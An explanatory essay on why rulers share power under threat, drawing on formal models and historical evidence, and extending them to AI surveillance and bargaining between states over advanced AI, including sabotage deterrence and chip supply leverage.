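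So far, the ruler could not take back the permanent share. Suppose instead that the ruler can cancel the deal in half of all quiet years, and that the opposition cannot restore it until its next chance to revolt. Then even a permanent share of the entire prize would be worth only about 0.44, and the opposition would revolt although its chance of winning was still 50%. In such a country, strengthening the opposition could help keep the peace, because a stronger opposition can stop the ruler from cancelling the deal. Paine finds that this benefit sometimes outweighs the danger that the opposition will use its strength to attack.

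Mutual suspicion can also prevent a deal that would otherwise work. In Luo's model, an opposition that expects the ruler to grab more power has a reason to fight before it is too late, and a ruler who expects war soon has little reason not to grab it.

### Does history fit the theory?

Acemoglu and Robinson support their theory mainly with cases from European history. The British prime minister Earl Grey said the aim of his electoral reform, which became the Reform Act of 1832, was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Farm workers had rioted across the English countryside in the Swing riots of 1830. The reform of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, followed a sharp economic downturn and a riot in London's Hyde Park. Sweden's Conservatives gave in to full democracy in late 1918, when workers were protesting and revolution had broken out in Russia and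 Germany.

These cases fit the theory well, but Acemoglu and Robinson chose them. A politician's speech is also uncertain evidence of motive. Grey was trying to persuade a parliament of property owners, so he had reason to present reform as the cautious choice and perhaps to exaggerate the danger.

They also compare their explanation with some rivals. One is that Enlightenment ideas changed the elite's values. But those ideas had spread through Europe by the early nineteenth century, long before Germany and Sweden became democracies. Another is that parties extended the vote to win elections. But Britain's Conservatives lost the election the year after they passed the 1867 reform, which increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns, where the party was weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where it was strong.

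Acemoglu and Robinson accept that votes for women are different. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they did not pose a serious threat of revolution. *Conquered or Granted?* tests the difference statistically with worldwide data since the beginning of representative government. It finds that elites gave poorer classes the vote in response to revolutionary threats, but parties gave it to women to win elections.

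*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) measures the fear of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries between 1820 and 1938, since a government's own reforms probably didn't cause revolutions abroad. According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a 75% increase in the odds that its neighbours would reform the vote. The association was stronger for countries that were close by or shared a language. But a revolution can spread democratic ideas as well as fear, and those ideas would also travel best between neighbours with the same language. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to reform.

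The Academy reports that Toke Aidt and Gabriel Leon studied sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007 and found that more intense riots led to moves towards democracy. They used changes in drought to isolate the effect of riots, which makes it less likely that political reform was causing the unrest. However, drought might also weaken a government in other ways, such as by reducing its tax revenue.

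Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, examined the 1832 reform in more detail. They counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the results of the 1831 election. Voters who had seen the violence firsthand were more likely to elect politicians who supported reform. Only about 344,000 people could vote, so this is evidence that fear changed the minds of a privileged minority. But fear influenced the reform through an election, whereas the theory treats the elite as a single decision-maker.

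Members of parliament also had other motives. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) compares the threat of revolution, public opinion and political expedience as explanations for the House of Commons vote of 22 March 1831. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform helped explain how members voted. A politician might respond to a peaceful crowd because it could turn violent or because its demands are popular, and it is hard to tell from a vote which reason mattered.

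These studies show that threats make reform more likely, which many other theories would also predict, but none of them directly tests the commitment problem. Acemoglu and Robinson's distinctive claim is that rare threats lead rulers to extend the vote, while frequent ones lead to payments. The main evidence for that claim is still the comparison of Germany with Britain and France.

Evidence from a larger number of countries is mixed. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman studied about 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000, and found that more than half involved the kind of conflict over wealth that the theory describes. The Academy takes this as support for the theory, since no other theory in the study did better. But a large minority of the transitions happened without such a conflict.

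Daniel Treisman's study of 270 episodes of democratisation since 1800 is a greater challenge to the theory. Popular mobilisation came before at least three quarters of them, as the theory predicts, but Treisman judged that rulers had deliberately chosen democracy in only about a third. In the rest, they had made mistakes such as misjudging their opponents' strength. The Academy, which had just honoured the theory, replies that Treisman's definition of a mistake is extremely broad. It also objects that he ruled out a deliberate choice whenever one authoritarian elite replaced another before the transition, which happened in 49% of cases. These objections suggest that one third is too low, but they don't show that most rulers calculated correctly.

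Researchers have also asked whether voters used their new power as the theory predicts. Aidt's *Democratization and the Size of Government* found that government spending per person in Western Europe between 1820 and 1913 was higher where more people could vote. The link between voting rights and tax revenue was U-shaped and may not be causal, and countries differed a great deal. It is harder to explain why the vote satisfied the poor if it brought them less money than Acemoglu and Robinson suppose.

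Some evidence suggests that the 1832 reform strengthened the people who benefited from it. *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan) found that areas that gained representation sent more petitions to parliament afterwards, partly because civil society groups there had become better organised. Petitions threaten a government far less than a coup does, so this is a mild form of the threat-enhancing effect, but it could have made the next reform harder to refuse.

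Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, dispute that the 1832 reform was mainly a concession to prevent revolution. The Whigs, Grey's party, first increased parliament's control over public money and then made parliament more independent of the Crown. Almost immediately afterwards, the state invested heavily in professional police forces, which had previously met strong opposition. Cox and colleagues argue that limits on the executive made this investment possible, because people had less to fear from a police force whose budget their own representatives controlled. If so, the reform gave more people a say in government and made the government better at repression, which could reduce its need for later concessions.

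## Why do these theories depend on how strong the state is?

In the worked example, the opposition had an even chance of winning a revolt. Few governments face an opponent that dangerous. Suppose its chance is 25% and everything else stays the same. The most generous temporary concession, the whole prize in every year of threat, is still worth 0.28 to the opposition, but a revolt is now worth only 0.25. The opposition therefore accepts temporary concessions, and the ruler does not have to give it a permanent share. About 89% of the prize in years of threat is enough. If the opposition had only a 5% chance of winning, 18% would be enough.

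State strength means how easily and reliably a government can defeat a given opponent, so it depends on the opponent. An army that easily scatters protesters may be useless against a mutiny by its own officers.

A strong state can also make opportunities to revolt rarer, but this can leave temporary concessions too small to prevent a revolt. Suppose better policing means that the opposition can revolt in only one year out of ten, but a revolt still has a 25% chance of success. The opposition now expects to wait so long for its next concession that temporary concessions are worth at most 0.19. It would revolt unless the ruler gave it a permanent share of about 7%. Temporary concessions are enough again once its chance of winning is below 10%, because a single year's prize is then worth more than a revolt, even if no other opportunity ever comes.

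When payment and force would both work, the ruler's choice depends partly on how much damage repression would do. If the opposition has a 25% chance of winning, fighting would leave the ruler with 0.75 on average before any damage, the same amount the ruler keeps after paying the opposition. Since any fighting does some damage, the ruler pays. Force becomes attractive only if repression does very little damage or victory brings something extra.

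### Weak, middling and strong challengers

An opposition with more soldiers is usually both more likely to win and able to revolt more often. In another of Paine's models, the challenger's ability to use force determines both. Paine finds that only challengers of middling strength revolt. The worked example gives the same pattern with three invented challengers:

| Challenger | Share of years in which it can revolt | Chance of winning | Most that temporary concessions are worth | Revolts without a permanent share? |
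|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 10% | 0.15 | No |
| Middling | 20% | 50% | 0.28 | Yes |
| Strong | 70% | 60% | 0.73 | No |

The weak challenger would probably lose a fight, so it accepts whatever the ruler offers. The strong challenger can threaten the ruler often enough to rely on the payments continuing. The middling challenger has a good chance of winning but few opportunities to fight, and it can't trust the ruler to keep paying between those opportunities.

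A ruler might therefore share power with a middling challenger to make it strong. But a challenger near the weak end of the middle range would need a lot of power before it could trust the payments. Paine finds that the ruler may then refuse to share, even though sharing would permanently prevent a revolt. The ruler would enjoy a high income for years, knowing that a violent challenge will eventually come. Sharing power with a weak challenger can leave the ruler worse off, because the challenger may become just strong enough to revolt.

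A government that gains strength over all its opponents could make some of them so weak that it doesn't need to give them a share. It could also reduce a strong opponent to middling strength and so cause a revolt.

### Paying an opponent to disarm

In Paine's model, the ruler can strengthen a challenger but cannot make it weaker than it was at the start, though real governments often try to do so. Powell's *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (2013) models a government in a weak state that faces an armed opposition. In each period, the government decides how much to offer the opposition and how fast to consolidate, which means removing the opposition's ability to resist. The opposition can accept the offer or fight to disrupt the consolidation.

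The result depends on what Powell calls coercive power, roughly the ability to weaken the opposition by lowering what it could expect from a fight. A government with coercive power always tries to monopolise violence. Whether it does so peacefully depends on the contingent spoils, which here are the greater security and economic activity that follow a monopoly. If these spoils are small, the government buys off the opposition and eliminates it as fast as it can without fighting, but if they are large, it tries to win by force.

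A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the size of the spoils matters. As before, both sides value next year's prize at 0.9 times this year's, and only a government monopoly brings the contingent spoils. The opposition has a 25% chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a fifth of whatever the winner gets. The government could instead disarm the opposition over ten years, reducing its chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points a year. To keep the opposition from fighting, the government gives it 38% of the prize in the first year, gradually less until it gives 20% in the tenth, and nothing after that.

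| Government's average yearly income | Monopoly raises the prize by 20% | Monopoly triples the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the opposition off over ten years | 0.87 | 1.50 |
| Fighting at once | 0.72 | 1.80 |

The government can wait for a monopoly if the gain from it is small, but if the gain is large, it loses more by waiting ten years than it would from the damage and risk of defeat in fighting. It may also be unable to buy off the opposition. If the opposition too could triple the prize by winning, it would want 114% of the present prize in the first year, which is more than the government has. In Powell's model, the government chooses how fast to disarm its opponent. This example fixes the speed, so its figures illustrate only part of the model.

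The opposition in the example has reason to accept the deal, because each year it gets as much as it could expect from a war at its current strength. But it ends with no income and no weapons, even though ten years of payments would look generous on their own. This is the reverse of power-sharing as Meng, Paine and Powell define it, since the deal shifts power to the side that pays. The two can be told apart by how the deal changes the recipient's ability to fight. For instance, a government might put a militia on the army's payroll. The fighters can punish the government for stopping their wages if they keep their weapons and their own commanders, but not if they hand in their weapons and are scattered among units led by army officers.

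Those who help a ruler consolidate power are also not guaranteed a share afterwards. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) studies three parties who at first divide the spoils of office according to their power. Two of them may join to remove the third, even though both foresee that they will turn on each other once they succeed.

### When only the government arms

Powell's opposition is armed from the beginning. Besley and Persson, in *The Logic of Political Violence* (2011), ask when each side would choose to raise an army in the first place. The group in office can hire soldiers with public money, while the opposition has to find them among its own people. Whoever ends up in power decides how to spend the government's revenue. What matters most is

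Z = (R − G) / w

where R is revenue, G is spending on public goods such as roads, and w is the wage. Z is the money left over for handouts, measured in wages. If Z is low, neither side thinks that power is worth an army, and there is peace. Above one threshold the government arms and the opposition does not, which is repression. Above a higher threshold both arm, and there is civil war. Besley and Persson assume that the government's first soldiers affect the outcome enough for it always to arm before the opposition does.

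The threshold for repression is

[(1 − θ) / (1 − 2θ) − γ] / e

Here θ is the share of handouts that institutions guarantee to the group out of power, γ is the opposition's chance of gaining office if nobody arms, and e is how much the government's first soldiers reduce that chance. Suppose θ is 0.1, γ is 0.3 and e is 0.5. The government then starts to repress when Z reaches 1.65. More effective soldiers lead it to repress over smaller prizes, so if they were twice as effective, it would start at about 0.83.

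Institutions have the opposite effect. If the losing group were guaranteed 40%, the threshold would rise from 1.65 to 5.4. With an even split there is no threshold, because holding office brings no extra money and nobody has a reason to fight for it.

Besley and Persson tested this with events that did not result from a government's own domestic politics. Natural disasters lower wages and attract aid, and a seat on the UN Security Council during the Cold War also brought aid. Both made civil war or repression more likely, but only in countries where institutions did little to protect the losing side. Most of the effect seems to have come through aid. Repression was most common in richer countries than those where civil war was common, as one would expect if a government needs some money and organisation to repress without provoking a war.

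### Do weak rulers share more?

To test whether strength discourages sharing, researchers need to measure strength without looking at who won. Kocher (2010), in *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable*, warns that many explanations of conflict fail to do this. For example, it is circular to say that an insurgency broke out in Afghanistan in 2006 because the state had little capacity, when the capacity meant is the capacity to prevent insurgencies. Kocher finds at least five separate things that scholars call state strength: centralised control, wealth, a professional bureaucracy, a ruler with few constraints, and military equipment. A country can have some of these without the others. Many communist states of the twentieth century, for instance, had powerful security forces but fairly low incomes.

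Anne Meng (2020) avoids the circularity by looking at leaders when they take office. The study covers 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010. According to Wescott's (2021) review of the book, Meng's strong leaders include founding fathers who led independence movements, leaders of successful coups, and rulers with oil income. A typical weak leader is the successor to a famous founder. Meng measures power-sharing with checkable facts, such as whether the constitution says who succeeds the president and whether someone other than the president serves as defence minister for a reasonable time.

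Leaders who started out weak were more likely to accept such constraints. Weak leaders who accepted them faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than weak leaders who did not. For strong leaders, the constraints made little or no difference to regime stability. Term limits mattered much less than succession rules because a term limit doesn't name an heir for others to rally around.

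Meng's *Accessing the State* explains the pattern with a model in which a leader and an elite divide a prize in each of two periods. The elite's chance of deposing the leader varies between periods. In one example, it can be anything from 0 to 80%, and a fight would leave 90% of the prize. If the chance is 70% today, a rebellion is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26 over both periods. The leader can offer all of today's prize, worth 1, and the elite expects another 0.36 tomorrow, so it stays loyal. If the chance is 78%, a rebellion is worth 1.40, and even all of today's prize is not enough to prevent it. But the leader can also appoint members of the elite to posts that make them more able to depose the leader in future. If tomorrow's chance can then no longer fall below 10%, the elite expects just enough extra to accept. A leader who will usually be strong can therefore be forced to make such appointments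 when exceptionally weak.

The measure of strength is imperfect because it counts coup leaders as strong, even though a coup shows that soldiers in that country can remove a president. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* also compares Tanzania and Guinea, which fit the argument unevenly. Tanzania under Julius Nyerere adopted term limits and a clear line of succession, and has since had four peaceful changes of leader. Guinea under Sékou Touré had a ruling party and regular elections, but Touré replaced defence ministers often and left the post of defence minister or prime minister empty for much of the time. When he died in 1984, the army took over and abolished the party, parliament and constitution. The comparison is good evidence that constraints on a leader affect what happens later, but worse evidence that a leader's weakness produces those constraints, since Nyerere, like Touré, was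 a founding father.

The political scientist Ken Opalo came to almost the opposite conclusion about African legislatures. He and Meng reviewed each other's books in the newsletter *Democracy and Autocracy* (2021). Opalo argues that secure leaders, such as Jomo Kenyatta in Kenya, could safely give parliament some independence, while insecure ones, as in Zambia, feared that rivals would use it to organise against them. Meng asks why a secure leader would concede anything. Opalo replies that new states could hardly do without a legislature, so their leaders were deciding only how much power to give it. He adds that having a legislature helped leaders manage rivals and learn who was popular.

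Part of the disagreement between Meng and Opalo is over what "strength" means. Meng measures how strong leaders are when they take office, while Opalo measures their ability to monitor and balance rivals, which can change. Kenyatta, for example, began with a limited following in the ruling party but later gained strength through the provincial administration. Meng and Opalo also study different institutions, and a seat in parliament rarely gives anyone as much force as the defence ministry does. A secure ruler may well share power that nobody can easily use to stage a coup. Meng's evidence seems closer to the question of who will hand over power that could be used against them, and weakness appears to matter more in those cases.

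### What AI does to strength at home

The best evidence that AI affects a government's strength comes from surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies facial recognition in China. It combines data on 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition firms.

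Unrest led local police to buy more AI. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits did desk work.

Measuring whether the AI worked was harder, because the police bought it in places that were already prone to unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather conditions that make protests more likely, whatever the police have bought. Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, and about half as much effect where they had built up both AI and cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect. Neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that better government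 in places with AI explains the result. The estimate for AI without cameras is fairly uncertain, and in its simplest version narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Police spending on repression also funded better technology. In the two years after a firm won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, including some for ordinary commercial customers. Firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Even so, Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their data also predate general-purpose models that police could use to read messages or write reports.

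In the worked example, facial recognition would mainly make revolts rarer. If it didn't change an opponent's chance of success once a revolt began, it could make temporary concessions less believable. An opponent with its own soldiers, such as a faction of the army, might then use a rare opportunity to fight instead of trusting the ruler. Ordinary protesters seldom have much chance of seizing power, so a ruler who can easily identify them has less reason to give them anything.

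AI might also raise Z, the prize for holding power in Besley and Persson's formula. Taxes on AI companies would increase government revenue (R), and wages (w) could fall if AI did people's work more cheaply. Where institutions did not protect the losing side, a higher Z could move a government from peace to repression. But if Z rose far enough, the opposition would arm too, so more revenue would not necessarily make a government safer.

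Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe two dangers of AI that is as capable as skilled adults at most mental tasks. The state could become a "despotic Leviathan" that can watch and control everybody, or an "absent Leviathan" that loses its authority because companies and other private groups use AI better than it does.

Governments often use new technology badly. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed the firms did not exist, but officials were slow to act because nobody had set up a procedure for following up the warnings. The Chinese police did better partly because they also bought cameras and changed whom they hired. Surveillance probably favours governments more than many other uses of AI do, since few private groups could match a government's cameras and identity records.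 If most of the benefit came from general-purpose models that anybody could rent, a government's opponents would gain too, and the balance of power between them might change much less.

### When strength makes sharing easier

Everything so far suggests that strong governments share less, but some kinds of strength help them share. In the worked example, even a share of the whole prize could not keep the peace if the ruler could often cancel the deal. A court or parliament that can prevent this therefore makes a smaller share acceptable. Besley and Persson's peaceful countries are strong in this sense, because the group in power cannot keep everything for itself. On Kocher's list, by contrast, a lack of constraints on the ruler counts as strength. A president who can defeat any opponent may still have too few constraints to make a credible promise.

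Checks on a government may even make the state more capable. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) models a state and a society that each invest in their own power, partly to stay ahead of the other. If one side is far ahead, the other gives up, and the leader has less reason to invest. If they are evenly matched, both keep investing, and the state becomes more capable than a despotic one would. The paper's examples are Switzerland, where the two sides were fairly balanced, Prussia, where the state dominated, and Montenegro, where clans prevented a central state from forming. The theory is hard to test because it traces such different results to small differences centuries ago. But if it is right, a government that used AI to get far ahead of its citizens might end up with a less capable state than one whose citizens could keep up.

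Investors usually have reason to fear that an unconstrained ruler will seize a successful company, but AI could make even a dictator's promise not to do so more believable. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government with a lasting need for new surveillance software has more reason to leave the companies that write it alone, because it cannot easily make the software itself. This dependence would not protect the people whom the software identifies.

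## Do the theories hold between states?

The theories so far describe a ruler and opponents in the same country. For military-relevant AI, the leading state takes the place of the ruler, and an outside state that of the opposition. The prize is control of the most capable AI and the spoils that come with it. A revolt becomes any step an outside state might take against that control at some loss to itself, such as going to war, sabotaging AI projects, withholding supplies or building a rival system.

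| At home | Between states | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Leading state | It controls the AI only through private companies |
| Opposition | Outside state | It has its own territory, taxes and army |
| Revolt | War, sabotage, denial of supplies or a rival programme | Most of these damage the prize without capturing it |
| Temporary concession | Licensed use, money or a promise to slow down | The leading state can withdraw it within days |
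| Institutional concession | A veto, joint ownership or a copy of the weights | No court or parliament can enforce it |
| Consolidation | A lead so large that nobody can threaten it | The leading state need not disarm anyone, only pull ahead |

### Where the translation strains

The most obvious difference is that no court can enforce a deal between states. But Luo made much the same point about dictatorships, where only people who can fight can hold the ruler to a deal. International politics looks more like Chad in 1979, with its three armed parties, than like Britain in 1832.

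Outside states start from a better position than most rebels. In the worked example, an opposition that lost a revolt got nothing from then on. A country whose AI programme fails loses the money it spent, but it keeps its territory and its army. Outside states can also leave a bargain. If Japan dislikes the terms for American AI, it can buy from someone else or make do with a worse system of its own.

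Revolt and sabotage also differ in what the attacker gains. Rebels who win take over the treasury, but a state that destroys a foreign data centre does not get the AI that ran there. It would have to steal the weights to get even part of what the owner had. A threat of sabotage is therefore believable only if the attacker would be better off with the AI destroyed than in foreign hands. China might see it that way if it expected Washington to use the AI to dominate it. Japan would lose a useful service and anger its protector.

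A government's power over its own people and companies is a poor predictor of its power over other states. Facial recognition helps the Chinese police against protesters, but it wouldn't help China against the American navy. The US government can stop Anthropic from serving foreigners by sending a letter, but it has never managed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size and skill, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. So an outside state's chance of winning, p in the worked example, depends on what is at stake as well as on who has the better weapons, and a state that fears for its survival will accept a high risk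 of nuclear war.

### When a threat can replace a court

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor needed the vote because they could threaten the elite only occasionally. A state with a standing army can threaten its opponent every year, so, like the strong challenger in Paine's model, it can rely on temporary concessions without a parliament or treaty court to guarantee them. If it had a 50% chance of winning a war, giving it half the prize every year would be enough to keep the peace, even ignoring the damage a war would do.

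But such a deal need not include any say over the AI. It could consist of money or mutual promises of restraint, and the promises would last as long as each side remained a threat to the other. According to the theory, an opponent needs an institutional concession when its strength is temporary.

An outside state's strength may not last if the leading state's AI keeps improving. Suppose its chance of winning is 50% this year but will fall to q next year and stay there. If it accepts a deal now, it will later get only what its reduced strength can extract. To prevent a fight, the leading state must make a payment x this year that satisfies

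0.1x + 0.9q ≥ 0.5,

where 0.1 is the weight of this year and 0.9 the weight of all later years. If q is 45%, the payment must be at least 95% of the year's prize, which the leading state can just afford. If q is 44%, even the whole prize is not enough.

The damage from war makes peace easier to keep. If a war would destroy half of what the winner gets, the leading state can secure peace as long as q stays above about 33%. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half, so a nuclear power might tolerate an even steeper decline. Sabotage is less destructive than war, however, so a state that expects to lose its leverage may try it while it still can.

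A permanent share would solve the problem if the outside state could keep it after becoming weak. A seat on a joint board would not be enough, because the leading state could ignore the board. The share would have to give the outside state power of its own, for example through a copy of the weights and the chips to run them. That brings back the threat-enhancing effect, and the leading state may refuse for the same reason as the ruler in the worked example.

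### Three responses to a rival's AI

Belfield considers the outside state's choice. The state learns that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years and sees this as a threat. It can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment, or threaten coercion.

Belfield expects most poorer countries to acquiesce. Great powers rarely do, though the Soviet Union ended without a major war and Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power.

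An agreement would need two main clauses. One would forbid deployment until developers had shown that the AI reliably does what they intend, a condition most governments could accept. The parties would share control through the other clause, which would settle what the AI may be used for. Cancer research would probably cause little dispute, but physics research might cause more because it could lead to new weapons. Even using AI to prevent global catastrophes could be controversial if it required surveillance of other countries.

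Coercion can escalate from sanctions to covert operations to military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme, for example, faced sanctions, a cyberattack on its centrifuges and threats of bombing. Each step may only delay a determined rival, which creates pressure to take the next one. Belfield thinks an agreement may be the least bad response, but is unsure whether states could make their promises believable.

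In the theory's terms, an outside state that acquiesces is acting as a weak challenger, and one that uses coercion is staging a revolt. The leading state has a reason to negotiate only if it takes the threat of coercion seriously, so whether it negotiates depends largely on what outside states can do to it.

### Attacks on AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers may soon deter one another from racing to superintelligence. A state that saw a rival's project as a danger to its survival would first try covert sabotage and cyberattacks. If those failed, it could bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would make an open bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state would strike first to stop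 a rival's project, rather than retaliate after an attack.

MAIM would give a rival a crude veto that nobody had agreed to. China might be able to stop American companies from handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, but it could not decide what they built. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) treats such a handover as the clearest case for sabotage.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and puts a rough probability on each:

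1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives a chance of about 25% that the whole sequence occurs, including the United States giving in. The chance of at least a six-month delay is 42%, because Delaney defines the second claim to include that delay. These are one researcher's guesses, but they separate the ability to hurt the leading state from the ability to change its policy.

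Critics doubt that the threat would be clear enough to work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, so a leading state could enlarge its training runs gradually without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Sabotage could also provoke a war, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states may misread what they see. If China bought chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake the purchase for a race to superintelligence, and the United States might strike for no reason. Analysts might also miss a better algorithm altogether; DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

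Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats often deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Their reply deals well with the complaint about unclear red lines but poorly with the danger of mistakes, because a vague threat is easier to misunderstand.

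Researchers at RAND raised a different objection, that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to MAIM or is attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope to keep it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that carrying on would force the state to spend heavily on protection and would expose its intentions. The state would also lose less by giving in if its rival accepted the same limits. Delaney thinks China might well accept them if it feared superintelligence enough to attack.

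Such an attack is hard to deter by threatening to respond in kind. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state that is losing the race might gladly lose its own data centres in exchange for destroying the leader's more valuable ones. The leading state would have to threaten something worse than damage to its rival's data centres, and the rival might not believe the threat.

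Wildeford and Delaney also wrote that governments consider missile strikes on data centres unacceptable. Two wars in 2026 have weakened this point. In March, according to Mint's *Decoded*, Iranian drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon still could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the sites. In October, Ukrainian drones hit the three main data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that Yandex had practised for the loss of one of its six centres but lost three in four days. Most experts expect repairs to take months or years. The sites housed three supercomputers with American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity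 before the strikes, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

A fairly cheap drone can disable AI computing, and a country without nuclear weapons may use one against a country with thousands of warheads. But Ukraine and Russia had been at war for more than four years, and Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk to AI*. Nothing suggests that Ukraine or Iran wanted a say over anyone's AI. A peacetime attack on Virginia would be far more dangerous for China, and the strikes of 2026 are little evidence of whether Washington would believe a threat of one.

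Protecting AI projects could make deterrence less stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see the other's project and damage it. If data centres became safe from hackers and saboteurs, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should want data centres to be in remote places and to have less than the best possible cybersecurity. Few governments would accept this, since weaker cybersecurity would also make theft easier.

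Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an opponent's AI-enabled forces, regardless of who reaches AGI first. If both sides could survive the other's lead, neither would have much reason to attack. But an outside state that could no longer damage the leader's AI would lose its main means of demanding a share in it.

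### Supplies, markets and talent

A supplier can pressure the leading state without using force. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, these supply chains are easy to disrupt, and a major power could hold up deliveries of top AI hardware for months or even years.

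A supplier can threaten to withhold deliveries in any year, because chip factories always need new machines, spare parts and repairs. It can resume deliveries once it gets what it wants, and it does not have to win a war or guess how close anyone is to superintelligence. However, the chips already in American data centres would keep working, so if AI improved quickly enough, the leading state might finish what it was building before the shortage affected it.

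Suppliers also depend on their customers. ASML would lose sales if it withheld its machines, which also contain American parts. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, relies on the United States for much of its defence. Taiwan is in an even weaker position because it needs American support against a possible Chinese invasion. It could hardly risk closing its factories to American buyers, even if those factories are impossible to replace.

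China has fewer reasons to hold back. In October 2025 it announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Within weeks, both governments agreed to suspend their latest restrictions for a year. The deal fits the theory well because two powers that could hurt each other exchanged temporary concessions without either gaining a say in the other's decisions.

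Dependence on a foreign supplier also gives the leading state a reason to find another source. *Superintelligence Strategy* urges the United States to make more advanced chips at home. This is a form of consolidation, since the supplier loses its leverage once the new factories work. A supplier that expects this should ask for lasting concessions early.

The leading state can also withhold technology. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage proposes that access to new chips, design software and large-scale cloud computing depend on meeting agreed safety standards. Penalties could include tariffs, visa bans and remotely switching off hardware. The United States is in a better position to impose most of these measures on other states than they are to impose them on it.

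Access to markets is weaker leverage. If the European Union banned an American model, the company would lose a large part of its income and the American government would lose some tax revenue, but the American armed forces could still use the model. The ban would also deprive European companies of a tool that their competitors had. A ban might persuade a company to change a product for European customers, but a government that saw the AI as essential to its security would probably accept the lost sales.

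A foreign government can't easily use talent as leverage because talent belongs to individuals. Many researchers at American companies come from abroad, but India could not easily call its engineers home. Like the medieval merchants, the engineers can demand better terms by threatening to leave, though this would help them more than the countries they came from. Their leverage will shrink if AI does more of the research.

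### Building a rival programme

An outside state can also try to build its own AI. This is less dangerous than war, and even an inferior system could reduce its dependence. Suppose access to American AI is worth 10 a year to an ally, while its own system would be worth 6 after costs. The ally will rent American AI if it trusts the service. If it expects interruptions to take away half the benefit on average, renting is worth 5, and it will build. An enforceable guarantee of access could then keep it as a customer.

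Now suppose the ally's own system would be worth only 2. The ally would keep renting without a guarantee, so the leading state would have no need to offer one. The threat to build therefore works only for countries that could build a reasonably good system. The leading state may give up little by offering those countries a guarantee, since it keeps the income and some influence.

China already has a strong programme. Mueller suggests that its leaders might choose to follow closely behind the Americans, copy what works and put it to use faster. They may also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. If so, China would rather spy on American projects than destroy them. It would be less likely to attack, but it would also have less reason to bargain for a share of control.

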